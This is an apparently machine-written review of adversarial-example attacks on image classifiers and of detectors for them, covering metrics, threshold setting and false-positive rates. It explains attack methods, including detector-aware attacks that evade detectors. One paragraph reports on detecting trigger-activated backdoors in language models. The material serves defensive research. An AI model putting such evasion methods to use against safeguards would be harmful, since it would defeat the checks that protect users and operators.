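# Supervised and unsupervised detectors of adversarial examples: false positives at high detection rates

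## Adversarial examples and the detectors built to catch them

An adversarial example is an input that somebody has altered slightly so that a machine-learning model misclassifies it. The best-known cases are photographs with changes too faint for a person to notice, but altered inputs can also fool spam filters and malware scanners. A detector is a second program that runs beside the model and flags inputs that look tampered with. Some detectors learn from examples of attacks, while others learn only from clean inputs, which nobody has altered to fool the model. Both kinds flag some clean inputs by mistake, and they do so more often as the operator tunes them to catch more attacks.

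The standard illustration comes from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), in which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy changed the colour values in a photograph of a panda by .007, about the smallest step that an ordinary 8-bit image can record. This changed the label given by GoogLeNet, a Google image classifier, from "panda" to "gibbon". A later review, *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019), reprints the picture with both labels.

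Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*, give the usual formal definition. A classifier f takes an image x, which is a list of d numbers between 0 and 1, and computes a score fₖ(x) for each class k. Its label is the class with the highest score. If the correct label is y, then x′ is an adversarial example for x when

arg maxₖ fₖ(x′) ≠ y,  ‖x′ − x‖ₚ ≤ ε,  x′ ∈ [0, 1]ᵈ.

An adversarial example is an altered image that is still valid, lies within a distance ε of the original, and has the wrong top-scoring class. The limit ε is the perturbation size. An attack is targeted if the attacker wants one particular wrong label, and untargeted if any wrong label will do. *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) uses "adversarial" more broadly, for every image that an attack produces, including the ones that the classifier still gets right.

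Goodfellow and colleagues explain that such small changes are powerful because they add up. A linear model multiplies each input value by a weight and sums the results. If an attacker moves each of the n values by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the sum rises by ε·m·n, where m is the average size of a weight. This shift grows with n, and even a small image has thousands of values. Random noise mostly cancels out in the same sum. This fits an earlier finding, repeated by Kurakin and colleagues, that adversarial examples fool models far more often than noise does, even when the noise is much larger.

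### Perturbation size and the test datasets

The p in the definition selects a norm, which measures how far apart two images are. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, describe the three most widely used. L0 counts the pixels that differ, and L2 is straight-line distance. L-infinity is the largest change to any single value, so an attacker may change every pixel as long as no value changes too much. Some tests also use L1, the sum of the absolute changes. Carlini and Wagner add that none of these perfectly measures how similar two images look to people.

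A perturbation size means little without its norm. An L-infinity limit of 8/255 lets each colour value change by up to 8 on the usual scale of 0 to 255. On a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, which has 3,072 values, that permits an L2 distance of up to about 1.74. Sizes also vary widely within one norm. On the same image collection, *Learning to Verify* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026) tests its detector with L-infinity changes of up to 8/255, or about 0.03, while *NeuroTrace* (Ben Hmida and Khan, 2026) allows up to 0.3. Any comparison of their results should mention this difference.

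Four public image collections recur in this literature, and Aldahdooh, Hamidouche and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models*, used all of them to compare eight detectors:

- MNIST has 70,000 grey images of handwritten digits.
- CIFAR-10 has 60,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes, from airplanes to trucks.
- SVHN has 99,289 colour images of digits cropped from photographs of house numbers.
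- Tiny-ImageNet has 110,000 colour images of 64 by 64 pixels in 200 classes, and is a reduced version of the larger ImageNet.

The classifiers that Aldahdooh and colleagues attacked correctly classified about 99% of clean test images on MNIST, 95% on SVHN, 89% on CIFAR-10 and only 65% on Tiny-ImageNet. MNIST is the hardest of the four to attack with small changes. A one-step attack with an L-infinity limit of 32/255 left the MNIST classifier at 77% accuracy but cut the CIFAR-10 classifier to 11%. An MNIST pixel is essentially ink or no ink, as Goodfellow and colleagues point out, so turning one into the other takes a large change. Perturbation sizes for MNIST therefore tend to be much larger than those for the other datasets.

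### The attacks

In *HopSkipJumpAttack*, Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019) sort attackers by how much of the model they can access. A white-box attacker can access the whole model, including the weights. A black-box attacker sees only the model's outputs, either the full set of class scores (a score-based attack) or just the final label (a decision-based attack).

White-box attacks mostly work through the gradient, which tells the attacker how the model's loss, a measure of how wrong its output is, would respond to a small change in each input value. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), from Goodfellow and colleagues, takes one step:

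x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(x, y)).

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) moves every value up or down by ε, whichever raises the loss L. The basic iterative method (BIM), from Kurakin and colleagues, takes many smaller steps and after each one clips any value that is more than ε from the original. Projected gradient descent (PGD) does the same from a random starting point inside the allowed region, and is often run from several such points. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, restarted PGD 100,000 times on each of a few images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. They conjectured that no other attack based on gradients alone would do much better. The extra steps make the attacks more effective. With a limit of 8/255, the CIFAR-10 classifier of Aldahdooh and colleagues kept 14% accuracy under FGSM, 2% under BIM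 and less than 1% under PGD.

Other white-box attacks try to make the change as small as possible instead of spending a fixed allowance. The Carlini-Wagner attack (CW) minimises

‖x′ − x‖ + c · g(x′),

where c is a constant and g is a penalty that stops falling once the wrong class outscores every other class by a chosen margin. A wider margin, which the literature calls higher confidence, gives an example that the model misclassifies more firmly, usually at the price of a larger change. Carlini and Wagner built the attack to break defensive distillation, a training method that had cut the success of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%. Theirs succeeded every time.

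*DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) introduced an attack of the same name that treats the classifier as linear around the current image, steps to the nearest boundary between classes, and repeats until the label flips. Its changes were on average about a fifth the size of FGSM's. The Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA) limits the number of altered pixels by ranking them by their influence on the class the attacker wants and changing only the most useful ones. *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2015) reports that JSMA reached a 97% success rate on MNIST while altering 4% of the pixels on average, or about 32 out of 784.

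Square is a black-box attack that needs only the model's class scores. It recolours a randomly placed square of the image, keeps the change if it lowers the correct class's score relative to the other classes, and repeats this with gradually smaller squares. HopSkipJump, also a black-box attack, needs only the predicted label. It starts with an image that the model already misclassifies and moves it toward the original along the boundary between classes. It finds the direction to move by making small random changes and recording which ones flip the label.

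Spatial transformation, the last of the nine, shifts and rotates the image. It has no limit ε, so it falls outside the formal definition above, and it is also fairly weak. In tests by Aldahdooh and colleagues, the CIFAR-10 classifier still classified 53% of the shifted and rotated images correctly, but none of the images altered by Square or HopSkipJump. However, Square's ε in those tests was large, at least 32/255.

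An attacker who cannot see inside the target model can also train a substitute, run a white-box attack on it, and use the resulting examples against the target. Such transferred attacks work because different models tend to make the same mistakes. Kurakin and colleagues fooled an image-recognition app on a phone this way, using a printed picture of a washing machine and no access to the app's model. Transferred attacks are less effective than direct white-box ones. A CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues had hardened by training it on PGD examples kept 64% accuracy under black-box and transferred attacks, and 46% under the strongest white-box ones. The terminology is inconsistent, as Chen and colleagues class transferred attacks as decision-based, while Aldahdooh and colleagues call them "gray box".

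### The detector beside the classifier

That 46% was a leading result in 2017, which suggests how hard it is to make a classifier answer correctly under attack. Aldahdooh and colleagues wrote in 2021 that some researchers had turned to detection because of this difficulty. A detector's task is more limited, since it does not have to recover the right label. It computes a score for each input, with higher scores being more suspicious, and flags the input if the score reaches a threshold.

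The design by Vashagh and Razavi-Far shows the parts clearly. They leave the classifier alone and train a second network, the verifier, to label the same images. If the classifier outputs the label ŷ for an image x, the detector score is

A(x) = 1 − π(ŷ | x),

where π(ŷ | x) is the probability that the verifier assigns to that label. Suppose the classifier's label is "truck". If the verifier gives "truck" a probability of 0.9, the score is 0.1 and the label probably stands. If the verifier gives it 0.02, the score is 0.98. To set the threshold, Vashagh and Razavi-Far run clean images through both networks and, for each predicted class, take the score that 95% of the clean images stay below. By construction, then, the detector flags about one clean image in twenty.

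The system gives no label to a flagged input. That is the right outcome for an attack, but when the input is clean, the user loses an answer that may well have been correct. Replacing the unmodified classifier with the verifier, whose training included attacked images, would lower accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images from 93% to 86%.

Detectors are supervised or unsupervised depending on their training data. A supervised detector learns from clean inputs and adversarial examples, which its builder has to generate with one or more attacks. Ben Hmida and Khan, for instance, train theirs on 800 clean images and 800 adversarial examples for each attack on CIFAR-10. An unsupervised detector learns only from clean inputs and flags inputs that differ too much from them. How the builder sets the threshold does not affect whether a detector counts as supervised. Vashagh and Razavi-Far set theirs using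 only clean images, but their detector is supervised because its verifier was trained on PGD examples.

Aldahdooh and colleagues distinguish three levels of attacker knowledge about a detector. With zero knowledge, the attacker is unaware of the detector and attacks only the classifier. With limited knowledge, the attacker knows the detector's type and the features it uses, but not its architecture or training data, and must build an approximation. With perfect knowledge, the attacker knows all of these and can search for an input that both fools the classifier and keeps the detector score low. An attacker who takes the detector into account is called detector-aware.

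An attacker can know the model without knowing the detector, and papers differ on which knowledge "white box" implies. In the experiments of Aldahdooh and colleagues, a "white box" attacker knows every weight of the classifier but nothing about the detector. Vashagh and Razavi-Far use "white-box" for an attacker who also knows the detector's decision rule. Results labeled white-box in two tables can therefore come from very different test conditions.

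There is direct evidence that attack examples help in building a detector. *SpaNN* (2025) describes a detector for adversarial patches, which are conspicuous patterns that an attacker places somewhere in an image. The paper compares two versions of the same detector network, one trained on attacked images and the other on clean images plus random inputs standing in for attacks. The version trained on real attacks was generally more accurate.

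But an attacker can choose an attack that the detector has never seen. Vashagh and Razavi-Far trained their verifier on PGD alone and then tested it with detector-aware attacks. At a false-positive rate of 5% on CIFAR-10, it caught 39% of PGD examples. It did equally well against two new attacks that used the same L-infinity limit, but it caught only 3% of examples from CW in the L2 norm. The comparison is not quite even, because CW was allowed an L2 distance of 3.0, while the L-infinity limit permits at most 1.74 on images of that size. On STL-10, which has larger images, the verifier caught 47% of PGD examples and 62% of CW examples. Image size may be part of the reason. At STL-10's original 96 by 96 pixels, the same L-infinity limit permits an L2 distance of about 5.2, so CW would have had the tighter limit.

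Training on attack data may help a supervised detector, but an attacker can choose a new attack after the detector is built. When neither a supervised nor an unsupervised detector has seen the attack before, does the supervised one still flag fewer clean inputs at the same detection rate?

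## Detection rate, false-positive rate and the threshold

Two numbers describe a detector's performance. The detection rate, also called the true-positive rate, is the share of adversarial examples that the detector flags. The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of clean inputs that it flags. A detector that flags 640 of 1,000 adversarial examples and 50 of 1,000 clean images has a detection rate of 64% and an FPR of 5%. Both numbers are needed because a detector that flags every input has the same 100% detection rate as a perfect detector, but its FPR is also 100%.

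### One curve and its summaries

Lowering the threshold can only add flags, so the detection rate and the FPR rise together. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the detection rate against the FPR for every possible threshold, from flagging nothing to flagging everything. Scores that carry no information give a straight diagonal line. A good detector's curve climbs steeply while the FPR is still close to zero.

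The area under the ROC curve, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen adversarial example scores higher than a randomly chosen clean input. A value of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. AUROC is convenient because it doesn't require choosing a threshold, but it also gives weight to thresholds nobody would use, such as those at which the detector flags half of all clean inputs.

Partial AUROC counts only the area under the ROC curve below a stated FPR. Raghuram, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2021), in *A General Framework For Detecting Anomalous Inputs to DNN Classifiers*, report it for FPRs below 20% and omit the full AUROC, which tends to make detectors look better than they are when attacks are rare. Dividing the partial area by the width of its FPR range gives the average detection rate over that range.

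Two other measures fix one rate and report the other. The detection rate at a fixed FPR suits an operator who knows how many false alarms users will tolerate. The FPR at 95% detection, often written FPR95, suits an operator who must catch nearly every attack and wants to know how often the detector will flag clean inputs.

These measures can give very different impressions of the same detector. Suppose that the clean scores of detector A follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and that its adversarial scores follow an equally wide curve with mean 2. Write Φ(z) for the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. Then

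AUROC = Φ(2/√2) ≈ 0.92.

An FPR of 5% requires a threshold of 1.645, and 64% of adversarial scores lie above it. For an FPR of 1%, the threshold rises to 2.326 and the detection rate falls to 37%. To catch 95% of adversarial examples, the operator has to lower the threshold to 2 − 1.645 = 0.355, which raises the FPR to 36%.

A hypothetical detector B has the same clean scores, but its adversarial scores have a mean of 3.16 and twice the standard deviation. Its AUROC is also 0.92.

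| Measure | What it gives | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | Chance that an adversarial example outscores a clean input | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Partial AUROC below 5% FPR, divided by 0.05 | Average detection rate while the FPR is under 5% | 0.48 | 0.71 |
| Detection rate at 5% FPR | Attacks caught if 1 clean input in 20 may be flagged | 64% | 78% |
| Detection rate at 1% FPR | Attacks caught if 1 clean input in 100 may be flagged | 37% | 66% |
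| FPR at 95% detection | Clean inputs flagged in order to catch 95% of attacks | 36% | 55% |

Detector B is much better for an operator who can accept few false alarms, and detector A is better for one who must catch 95% of attacks. AUROC does not show this difference. It also varies little in the range that matters most, where detection rates are high and FPRs are low. If the scores for clean and adversarial inputs follow two equally wide bell curves, an FPR of 5% at 95% detection corresponds to an AUROC of 0.990. An FPR of 0.1% at the same detection rate corresponds to 0.9996, which most tables would round to 1.00.

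Real detectors can also have a higher AUROC but a lower detection rate at a low FPR. In *PASA*, Bhusal, Clifford and colleagues (2024) describe an unsupervised detector that adds random noise to an image. It measures how much the noise changes the classifier's raw class scores and its feature attributions, which are estimates of how much each pixel contributed to the output. They tested it on PGD examples made from CIFAR-10 images with an L-infinity limit of 8/255. With a ResNet classifier, the AUROC was 0.83 and the detection rate at a 1% FPR was 13%. With a VGG classifier, the AUROC was lower, at 0.74, but the detection rate at the same FPR was 54%.

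The label FPR95 can also mislead. *TASTE* (2026) gives the usual definition, the false-positive rate at a 95% true-positive rate, but this does not specify which inputs count as positives. In work on adversarial examples, they are normally the attacks. Some research on out-of-distribution inputs, which differ in kind from the training data, treats the clean inputs as positives instead, so FPR95 means the share of unwanted inputs accepted when the detector accepts 95% of clean ones. Both readings happen to give 36% for detector A, but for detector B one gives 55% and the other 22%.

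### When attacks are rare

Even a low FPR can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose that 1 input in 1,000 is adversarial and that the detector has a detection rate of 95% and an FPR of 5%. Among 100,000 inputs there are 100 adversarial examples, and the detector flags 95 of them. It also flags 5% of the 99,900 clean inputs, which is 4,995. Only 95 of 5,090 alarms, or about 2%, are correct. In general, the share of correct alarms, called precision, is

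πD / (πD + (1 − π)F),

where π is the share of inputs that are adversarial, D is the detection rate and F is the FPR. With the same detection rate, an FPR of 1% brings precision to about 9%, and an FPR of 0.1% brings it to about half.

Test sets usually contain as many adversarial examples as clean inputs, so the precision that papers report is far higher than an operator should expect. In one CIFAR-10 test, Ben Hmida and Khan report 96% precision and a 97.5% detection rate against FGSM. With 200 images of each kind, that means 195 correct alarms and 8 false ones, an FPR of 4%. If 1 input in 1,000 were adversarial, the same detection rate and FPR would give a precision of about 2.4%.

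Raghuram and colleagues partly account for this by reporting average precision, which summarizes precision across thresholds. For PGD, they plot it against the share of adversarial examples in the test. That share is hard to predict in practice because the attacker decides how many attacks to send. The detection rate and the FPR do not depend on it, so they are the better basis for comparing detectors. An operator can then put a guess for the share, π, into the formula.

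### Setting the threshold from clean scores

An operator can set the threshold for a chosen FPR from clean scores alone, as Vashagh and Razavi-Far did. Yun, Masukawa and colleagues (2025), in *A Few Large Shifts*, give an exact rule. Sort n clean scores from lowest to highest and take as the threshold the score in position

k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉,

where α is the chosen FPR and the brackets mean rounding up. The detector flags any input that scores higher. With 1,000 clean scores and an α of 1%, k is 991, so nine of the scores lie above the threshold.

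The rule uses n + 1 instead of n to count the new input. If that input comes from the same source as the n clean inputs, it is equally likely to take any of the n + 1 places in the ranking, so its chance of scoring above the threshold is at most α. The rule needs at least 99 clean scores for an α of 1% and at least 999 for an α of 0.1%. With fewer, k is larger than n and no score can serve as the threshold.

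Raghuram and colleagues also estimate the FPR from clean inputs. Their printed formula selects the highest threshold that keeps the FPR within the limit, but that threshold would flag nothing, so they presumably mean the lowest.

The guarantee holds on average over possible sets of clean scores, so any one set may give a threshold that is too high or too low. If the scores have no ties, the true FPR of a threshold set by this rule follows a beta distribution with parameters n + 1 − k and k. The table shows the range that contains the true FPR in 95% of cases.

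| Clean scores used | Chosen FPR of 1% | Chosen FPR of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.5% to 1.7% | 0.003% to 0.37% |
| 10,000 | 0.8% to 1.2% | 0.05% to 0.17% |
| 100,000 | 0.94% to 1.06% | 0.08% to 0.12% |

The accuracy of the false-positive rate depends on how many clean scores lie above the threshold. With about ten, the typical error is 30% of the chosen rate, and with about a hundred it is 10%. With 1,000 clean scores and a target of 0.1%, the threshold is the highest score in the set, so a single unusual image can determine it.

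Small test sets cause the same problem when researchers measure the FPR. Ben Hmida and Khan report both the detection rate at a 1% FPR and the FPR at 95% detection, which is more than many papers do. But each of their main CIFAR-10 tests has only 200 clean images, so a 1% FPR is two false alarms. In one test they report an FPR of 0.0% at 95% detection, but with no false alarms among 200 images, the true FPR could still be as high as 1.5% (at 95% confidence).

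For two attacks on malware detectors, Ben Hmida and Khan report an AUROC of 100% but a detection rate of 0.0% at a 1% FPR. These figures cannot both be literally true, since a perfect ranking allows the detector to catch every attack with no false alarms. They explain that when the scores separate almost perfectly, the ROC curve can become degenerate at its extremes, which makes the detection rate at 1% FPR unstable, and they advise reading such entries together with the other measures. A perfect curve rises straight from 0% to 100% detection at an FPR of zero, so the software may have reported the value at the bottom of that vertical line instead of the top.

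### Why the false-positive rate changes on new data

Besides sampling error, reusing the same data can make the FPR in use differ from the chosen one. A network usually fits its training images better than new ones, so clean scores from those images can be too low, and so can a threshold based on them. Yun and colleagues therefore use separate clean data for each of three steps: fitting the detector's networks, putting its component scores on a common scale, and setting the threshold. They finish the first two steps before scoring any of the images for the third.

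Bhusal and colleagues measured how closely a detector's FPR on new images matches the chosen FPR. They held out 5,000 clean images from each training set and found thresholds that gave FPRs of 1%, 5% and 10% on those images. They then measured the FPR on test images for PASA and four other unsupervised detectors. They consider it highly unlikely that a detector will have the same FPR on both sets.

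The plot of chosen against measured FPRs shows that PASA did better than the other four detectors on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. On CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes, TWS, another detector that adds noise, had the lowest test FPRs. PASA still did better than MagNet, which measures how well a second network can reconstruct the image. With 5,000 clean scores, sampling error would usually move a 1% FPR only to somewhere between 0.7% and 1.3%, so larger gaps need another explanation.

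Bhusal and colleagues report that on CIFAR-10 with the VGG classifier, MagNet detected 98% of FGSM examples with a perturbation limit of 32/255 when its threshold was set for a 1% false-positive rate (FPR). That 1% is the FPR on the data used to set the threshold, and they warn that MagNet's high detection rates, especially with this classifier, come with high FPRs. A fair comparison would set every detector to the same FPR on the test images.

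The rule for combining PASA's two measurements could also have affected its FPR, and the paper describes that rule in two different ways. In one passage, PASA flags an input if either measurement fails its threshold, and in another, only if both fail. If each threshold has an FPR of 5%, the first rule gives an overall FPR between 5% and 10%, while the second gives at most 5%.

The test also left out clean images that the classifier mislabels, which probably makes the FPR look lower than it would be in use. Raghuram and colleagues, for example, expect their detector to give medium scores to clean inputs that the classifier gets wrong and low scores to those it gets right. The CIFAR-100 classifier in the PASA study has an accuracy of 64%, so the test left out more than a third of clean images, which a deployed detector would have to score.

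### Blurred, compressed and unusual inputs

In a test of attack detection, a blurred or heavily compressed photograph is a clean input, because nobody altered it to fool the model, and flagging it is a false positive. *TASTE*, which deals with out-of-distribution inputs, instead treats CIFAR-10 images with 19 common kinds of damage, including blur, fog and compression, as shifts that the detector should find.

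Damage of this kind can raise the FPR sharply. When Yun and colleagues added strong random noise to clean images, a threshold meant to give a 1% FPR flagged 12.38% of the noisy images, and one meant to give 5% flagged 17.51%. Kaul, Babar and colleagues (2026) write in *Provable Adversarial Detection* that their detector does not mistake natural corruptions for attacks, but their evidence covers only Gaussian noise, not blur or compression. They report an accuracy of 96.43% and an AUROC of 0.99 on that noise, and neither figure gives the FPR at a threshold set on undamaged images.

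*Adversarial Deepfake Generation and an Investigation of Purification-Based Adversarial Detection* (Kim, Kim and Woo, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on compression. Its method is meant to flag images altered to get past deepfake detectors. It crops an image in three ways, records how the outputs of eight deepfake detectors change, and passes the 24 changes to a classifier trained on clean and attacked images. In the first test, the AUROC was 0.981, with an FPR below 0.5% on clean computer-generated faces. Kim and colleagues then ran the system on a much larger and more varied collection and sorted the real images by estimated JPEG quality, where a lower number means heavier compression.

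| Estimated JPEG quality | Real images | FPR |
|---|---|---|
| Below 50 | 556 | 87.2% |
| 50 to 59 | 618 | 71.7% |
| 60 to 69 | 469 | 43.1% |
| 70 to 79 | 823 | 23.0% |
| 80 to 89 | 1,091 | 10.5% |
| 90 or more | 2,445 | 6.7% |

The FPR across all six groups is about 27%. The quality figures are estimates from visible block patterns, because the images came without a record of their processing. However, a small controlled test supports the same conclusion. Kim and colleagues altered 20 real images and compared the changes in the detectors' outputs with those typical of attacks, on a scale where 1 means an identical pattern. JPEG compression scored between 0.92 and 0.96, blur at most 0.77, and random noise between 0.64 and 0.89.

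The attack may be partly responsible, since Kim and colleagues designed it to survive JPEG compression. With suitable data, the system could still separate the two kinds of image. Its AUROC was 0.952 in another test, which used 400 attacked images and 400 compressed real ones. This suggests that the clean data used to build a detector should include the kinds of compression found in the images it will check.

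*SpecGuard* (2026) found a similar pattern when detecting backdoors in language models, hidden behaviours that a secret trigger sets off. Its score is an acceptance rate, which drops when the trigger is present. On clean inputs, the rate averaged about 0.83 for school maths problems but 0.68 for news summaries. A threshold set on the maths problems could therefore flag many clean summaries. The score still separated clean from triggered inputs on the summaries, with an AUROC of 0.874, so a new threshold would recover much of the performance.

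Detectors that test inputs in batches can also raise false alarms. *USAD* (Zhou, Tian and colleagues, 2026) compares a batch of inputs with a reference set of clean ones. It sets the threshold by repeatedly shuffling the two sets together and recording how large a difference arises by chance. This controls the false-alarm rate as long as clean batches come from the same distribution as the reference set, but Zhou and colleagues warn that a harmless shift in the distribution can also trigger an alarm. On CIFAR-10.1, a newer collection made to resemble CIFAR-10, the false-alarm rate stayed below 10%. This rate is a share of batches, so it is not comparable with the share of single images that other detectors flag.

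A shift in the data can also make a detector miss attacks. Kim and colleagues tried a second method, which measures how far an image's internal features lie from those of typical images. On a pilot set with 100 images of each kind, its AUROC was 1.000. They then used the full, more varied collection to redefine a typical image, which made the average distance 6.75 times as large. The pilot's decision rule no longer suited these distances, and the detector caught none of the team's own 1,002 adversarial images.

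## Supervised detectors: trained on clean and attacked inputs

Developers usually build a supervised detector in four steps:

1. Attack a set of images that the target model classifies correctly.
2. Reduce each image, clean or attacked, to a few numbers that should differ between the two groups. These numbers are the features.
3. Fit a binary classifier to the features.
4. Choose a threshold for the classifier's output.

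The usual choice in the third step is logistic regression. Given features z₁, z₂ and so on, it computes the detector score

A(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(b + w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + …))),

which always lies between 0 and 1. The fitting procedure picks the weights w and the constant b so that attacked images score close to 1 and clean ones close to 0. The weights therefore depend on which attacks the developer ran in the first step.

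The threshold can also depend on the attacked inputs used in training. Many classifiers come with a default threshold of 0.5. A developer who keeps it has not chosen a false-positive rate, and the rate can change each time they refit the classifier to a different attack. Setting the threshold from the scores of clean inputs avoids this.

Aldahdooh and colleagues describe a detector by Gong and colleagues that learns directly from clean and attacked images. Another, by Metzen and colleagues, attaches a classifier to one layer of the target model and generates new attacks during training. Detectors with hand-designed features are easier to analyze in parts, because the features can often be computed without attack data.

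### Kernel density and Bayesian uncertainty

KD+BU uses two features, kernel density and Bayesian uncertainty. Feinman, Curtin and colleagues designed it assuming that natural images fill only a small, smooth part of the space of all possible images, and that an attack pushes an image out of that part (*Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts*, 2017).

The density feature measures how close an image is to the training images of the class that the model predicts:

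K(x) = Σᵢ exp(−‖φ(x) − φ(xᵢ)‖² / σ²).

Here φ(x) is the list of activations in the model's last hidden layer, and the sum runs over the training images xᵢ of the predicted class. The bandwidth σ controls how quickly a training image's influence fades with distance. If an attack makes the model label a cat "truck", the altered image may still lie far from the training images of trucks, in which case K will be low.

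Density is less useful when the altered image lands close to the real trucks. The second feature can still help there if the image is also near a boundary between classes. It relies on dropout, a training technique that switches off randomly chosen units of a network. Feinman and colleagues leave dropout on after training and run each image through the network T = 50 times. Each run gives a slightly different list of class probabilities ŷₜ, and the uncertainty is their variance:

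U(x) = (1/T) Σₜ ‖ŷₜ‖² − ‖(1/T) Σₜ ŷₜ‖².

If the probabilities barely change from run to run, U is close to zero.

Neither feature requires attack data, and Feinman and colleagues also tried unsupervised detectors that put a threshold on just one of them. Their combined detector is supervised, because they fitted its logistic regression to training images and to versions of the same images altered with FGSM, BIM, JSMA and CW. Their abstract calls the method "oblivious to the attack algorithm", which is true of the features, but the regression weights depend on the attacks used in training. In the same paper, they criticise the detector by Metzen and colleagues for having to train on generated attacks, since future attacks might get past it.

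The weights matter because different attacks can push the uncertainty in opposite directions. Feinman and colleagues ran two versions of BIM on CIFAR-10. When the attack stopped as soon as the label changed, uncertainty rose for 83% of images. When it continued well past that point, uncertainty rose for only 4%, presumably because the images had moved deep into the wrong class. Density fell for 76% of images under the first version and 99% under the second. No single weight on uncertainty suits both versions, so the fitted value depends on the mix of attacks in the training set.

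On all the attacks together, the AUROC was 0.93 on MNIST, 0.90 on SVHN and 0.86 on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-10 it ranged from 0.72 for FGSM to 0.95 for the longer version of BIM. These 2017 results imply many false positives, even though the detector had trained on the same attacks. If the clean and adversarial scores followed two equally wide bell curves, an AUROC of 0.86 would mean an FPR of about 56% at 95% detection, and 0.93 would mean about 34%.

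### Why noisy images count as clean

The clean class in these tests included images with random noise. For FGSM and BIM, Feinman and colleagues added Gaussian noise with the same average L2 size as the attack. For JSMA and their version of CW, which change a limited number of pixels, they randomly chose as many pixels as the attack had altered and set each to its lowest or highest value. Ma, Li and colleagues followed this procedure in *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2018) and put the noisy images in the training set, labelled as clean.

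Ma and colleagues explain that a network should tolerate random noise, so a detector should not flag a noisy input as an attack. A detector trained only on clean and attacked images could learn to flag any disturbance. Including images with noise of the same size as the attack forces it to learn something more specific. Measurements by Feinman and colleagues suggest that noisy images are harder than clean ones to tell from attacks. On MNIST, 92% of FGSM examples had higher uncertainty than the original image, but only 80% had higher uncertainty than the noisy version.

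On SVHN, however, the noise cut the classifier's accuracy from 92% to 79%, so the clean class contained many images that the classifier got wrong.

Including noisy images also changes what the FPR measures. If a detector flags 2% of untouched images and 10% of noisy ones, a test with equal numbers of each gives an FPR of 6%, which describes neither group. Training on random noise also doesn't prepare a detector for every harmless change. Kim and colleagues found that JPEG compression can resemble an attack more closely than random noise does.

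### Local intrinsic dimensionality

Ma and colleagues argue that density can miss what is unusual about an adversarial example. They show two points, one normal and one adversarial, that have equal kernel densities and the same average distance to their 50 nearest neighbours. Local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) captures the difference in how those neighbours are spread out. It is 1.53 for the normal point and 4.36 for the adversarial one.

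The idea comes from geometry. Doubling the radius of a disc multiplies its area by 2², and doubling the radius of a ball multiplies its volume by 2³. The rate of growth therefore reveals the number of dimensions. For data points, the number of neighbours within a given distance takes the place of volume. If r₁ to rₖ are the distances from x to its k nearest neighbours, in increasing order, the estimate is

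LID(x) = −1 / [(1/k) Σᵢ ln(rᵢ / rₖ)].

With k = 4, neighbours at distances 1, 2, 3 and 4 give an LID of about 1.7, while neighbours at 3.4, 3.6, 3.8 and 4 give about 12.5. The second estimate is higher because most of a high-dimensional ball's volume lies near its surface, so neighbours in many dimensions tend to be at similar distances.

Attacks should raise this number. Natural images vary in relatively few ways, so a clean image and its neighbours lie near a surface of low dimension. An attack can change every pixel separately, which usually moves the image off that surface. Its neighbours may then come from several such surfaces and so span more dimensions than any single surface.

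The detector computes an LID for every layer of the target model from distances between activations. To save time, it looks for neighbours in a random batch of clean images instead of the full training set. Ma and colleagues found that a batch of 100 images and 20 neighbours can be enough. The detector uses attack data only to train a classifier that combines the LIDs from the different layers. Aldahdooh and colleagues use logistic regression for this.

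Ma and colleagues tested five attacks on three image datasets and found that LID generally did better than several earlier measures. They describe the detector as a proof of concept and ran the attacks at default settings, without looking for the strongest version. Aldahdooh and colleagues summarise the published results as an average detection rate of 90% or more on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, but their summary gives no FPR. They also note that later attacks evaded both LID and KD+BU.

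### Mahalanobis distance, layer by layer

*A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (Lee et al., 2018) compared LID with its own detector on CIFAR-10, using a ResNet classifier. At an FPR of 5%, LID caught 82.9% of CW examples and the paper's detector caught 95.8%. The paper calls this measure the true-negative rate at a 95% true-positive rate, because it treats clean images as the positives.

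Their detector models the activations of each class as a bell-shaped cloud. From the clean training images it computes the centre μⱼ of each class j and one covariance matrix S, shared by all classes, which describes how far the activations spread in each direction. The distance of a new image from the nearest class is

d(x) = minⱼ (f(x) − μⱼ)ᵀ S⁻¹ (f(x) − μⱼ),

where f(x) is the image's list of activations. This is the squared Mahalanobis distance. It measures each deviation against the usual spread in that direction. If two uncorrelated activations have standard deviations of 10 and 0.1, a shift of 1 adds 0.01 to d in the first and 100 in the second.

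Theory gives some support for the choice of a bell-shaped cloud. If every class has a Gaussian distribution with the same covariance, the probability of each class given f(x) has the form of a softmax, the function that turns a network's raw scores into probabilities. The term f(x)ᵀS⁻¹f(x) is the same for every class, so it cancels out of those probabilities. A softmax can therefore assign a high probability to one class even when the image is far from every class, while d(x) will be large. This argument does not prove that the activations of a real network are Gaussian, and Lee and colleagues say only that they might be. They also found that assigning each image to the class with the smallest distance was about as accurate as using the softmax, which further supports the choice.

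Two refinements follow. The first takes a small FGSM-like step on the input, but in the direction that reduces d(x), and then measures the distance again. In the experiments this separated normal and abnormal images more clearly. The second computes a distance d₁, d₂ and so on at every layer and adds them up with weights:

D(x) = α₁d₁(x) + α₂d₂(x) + …

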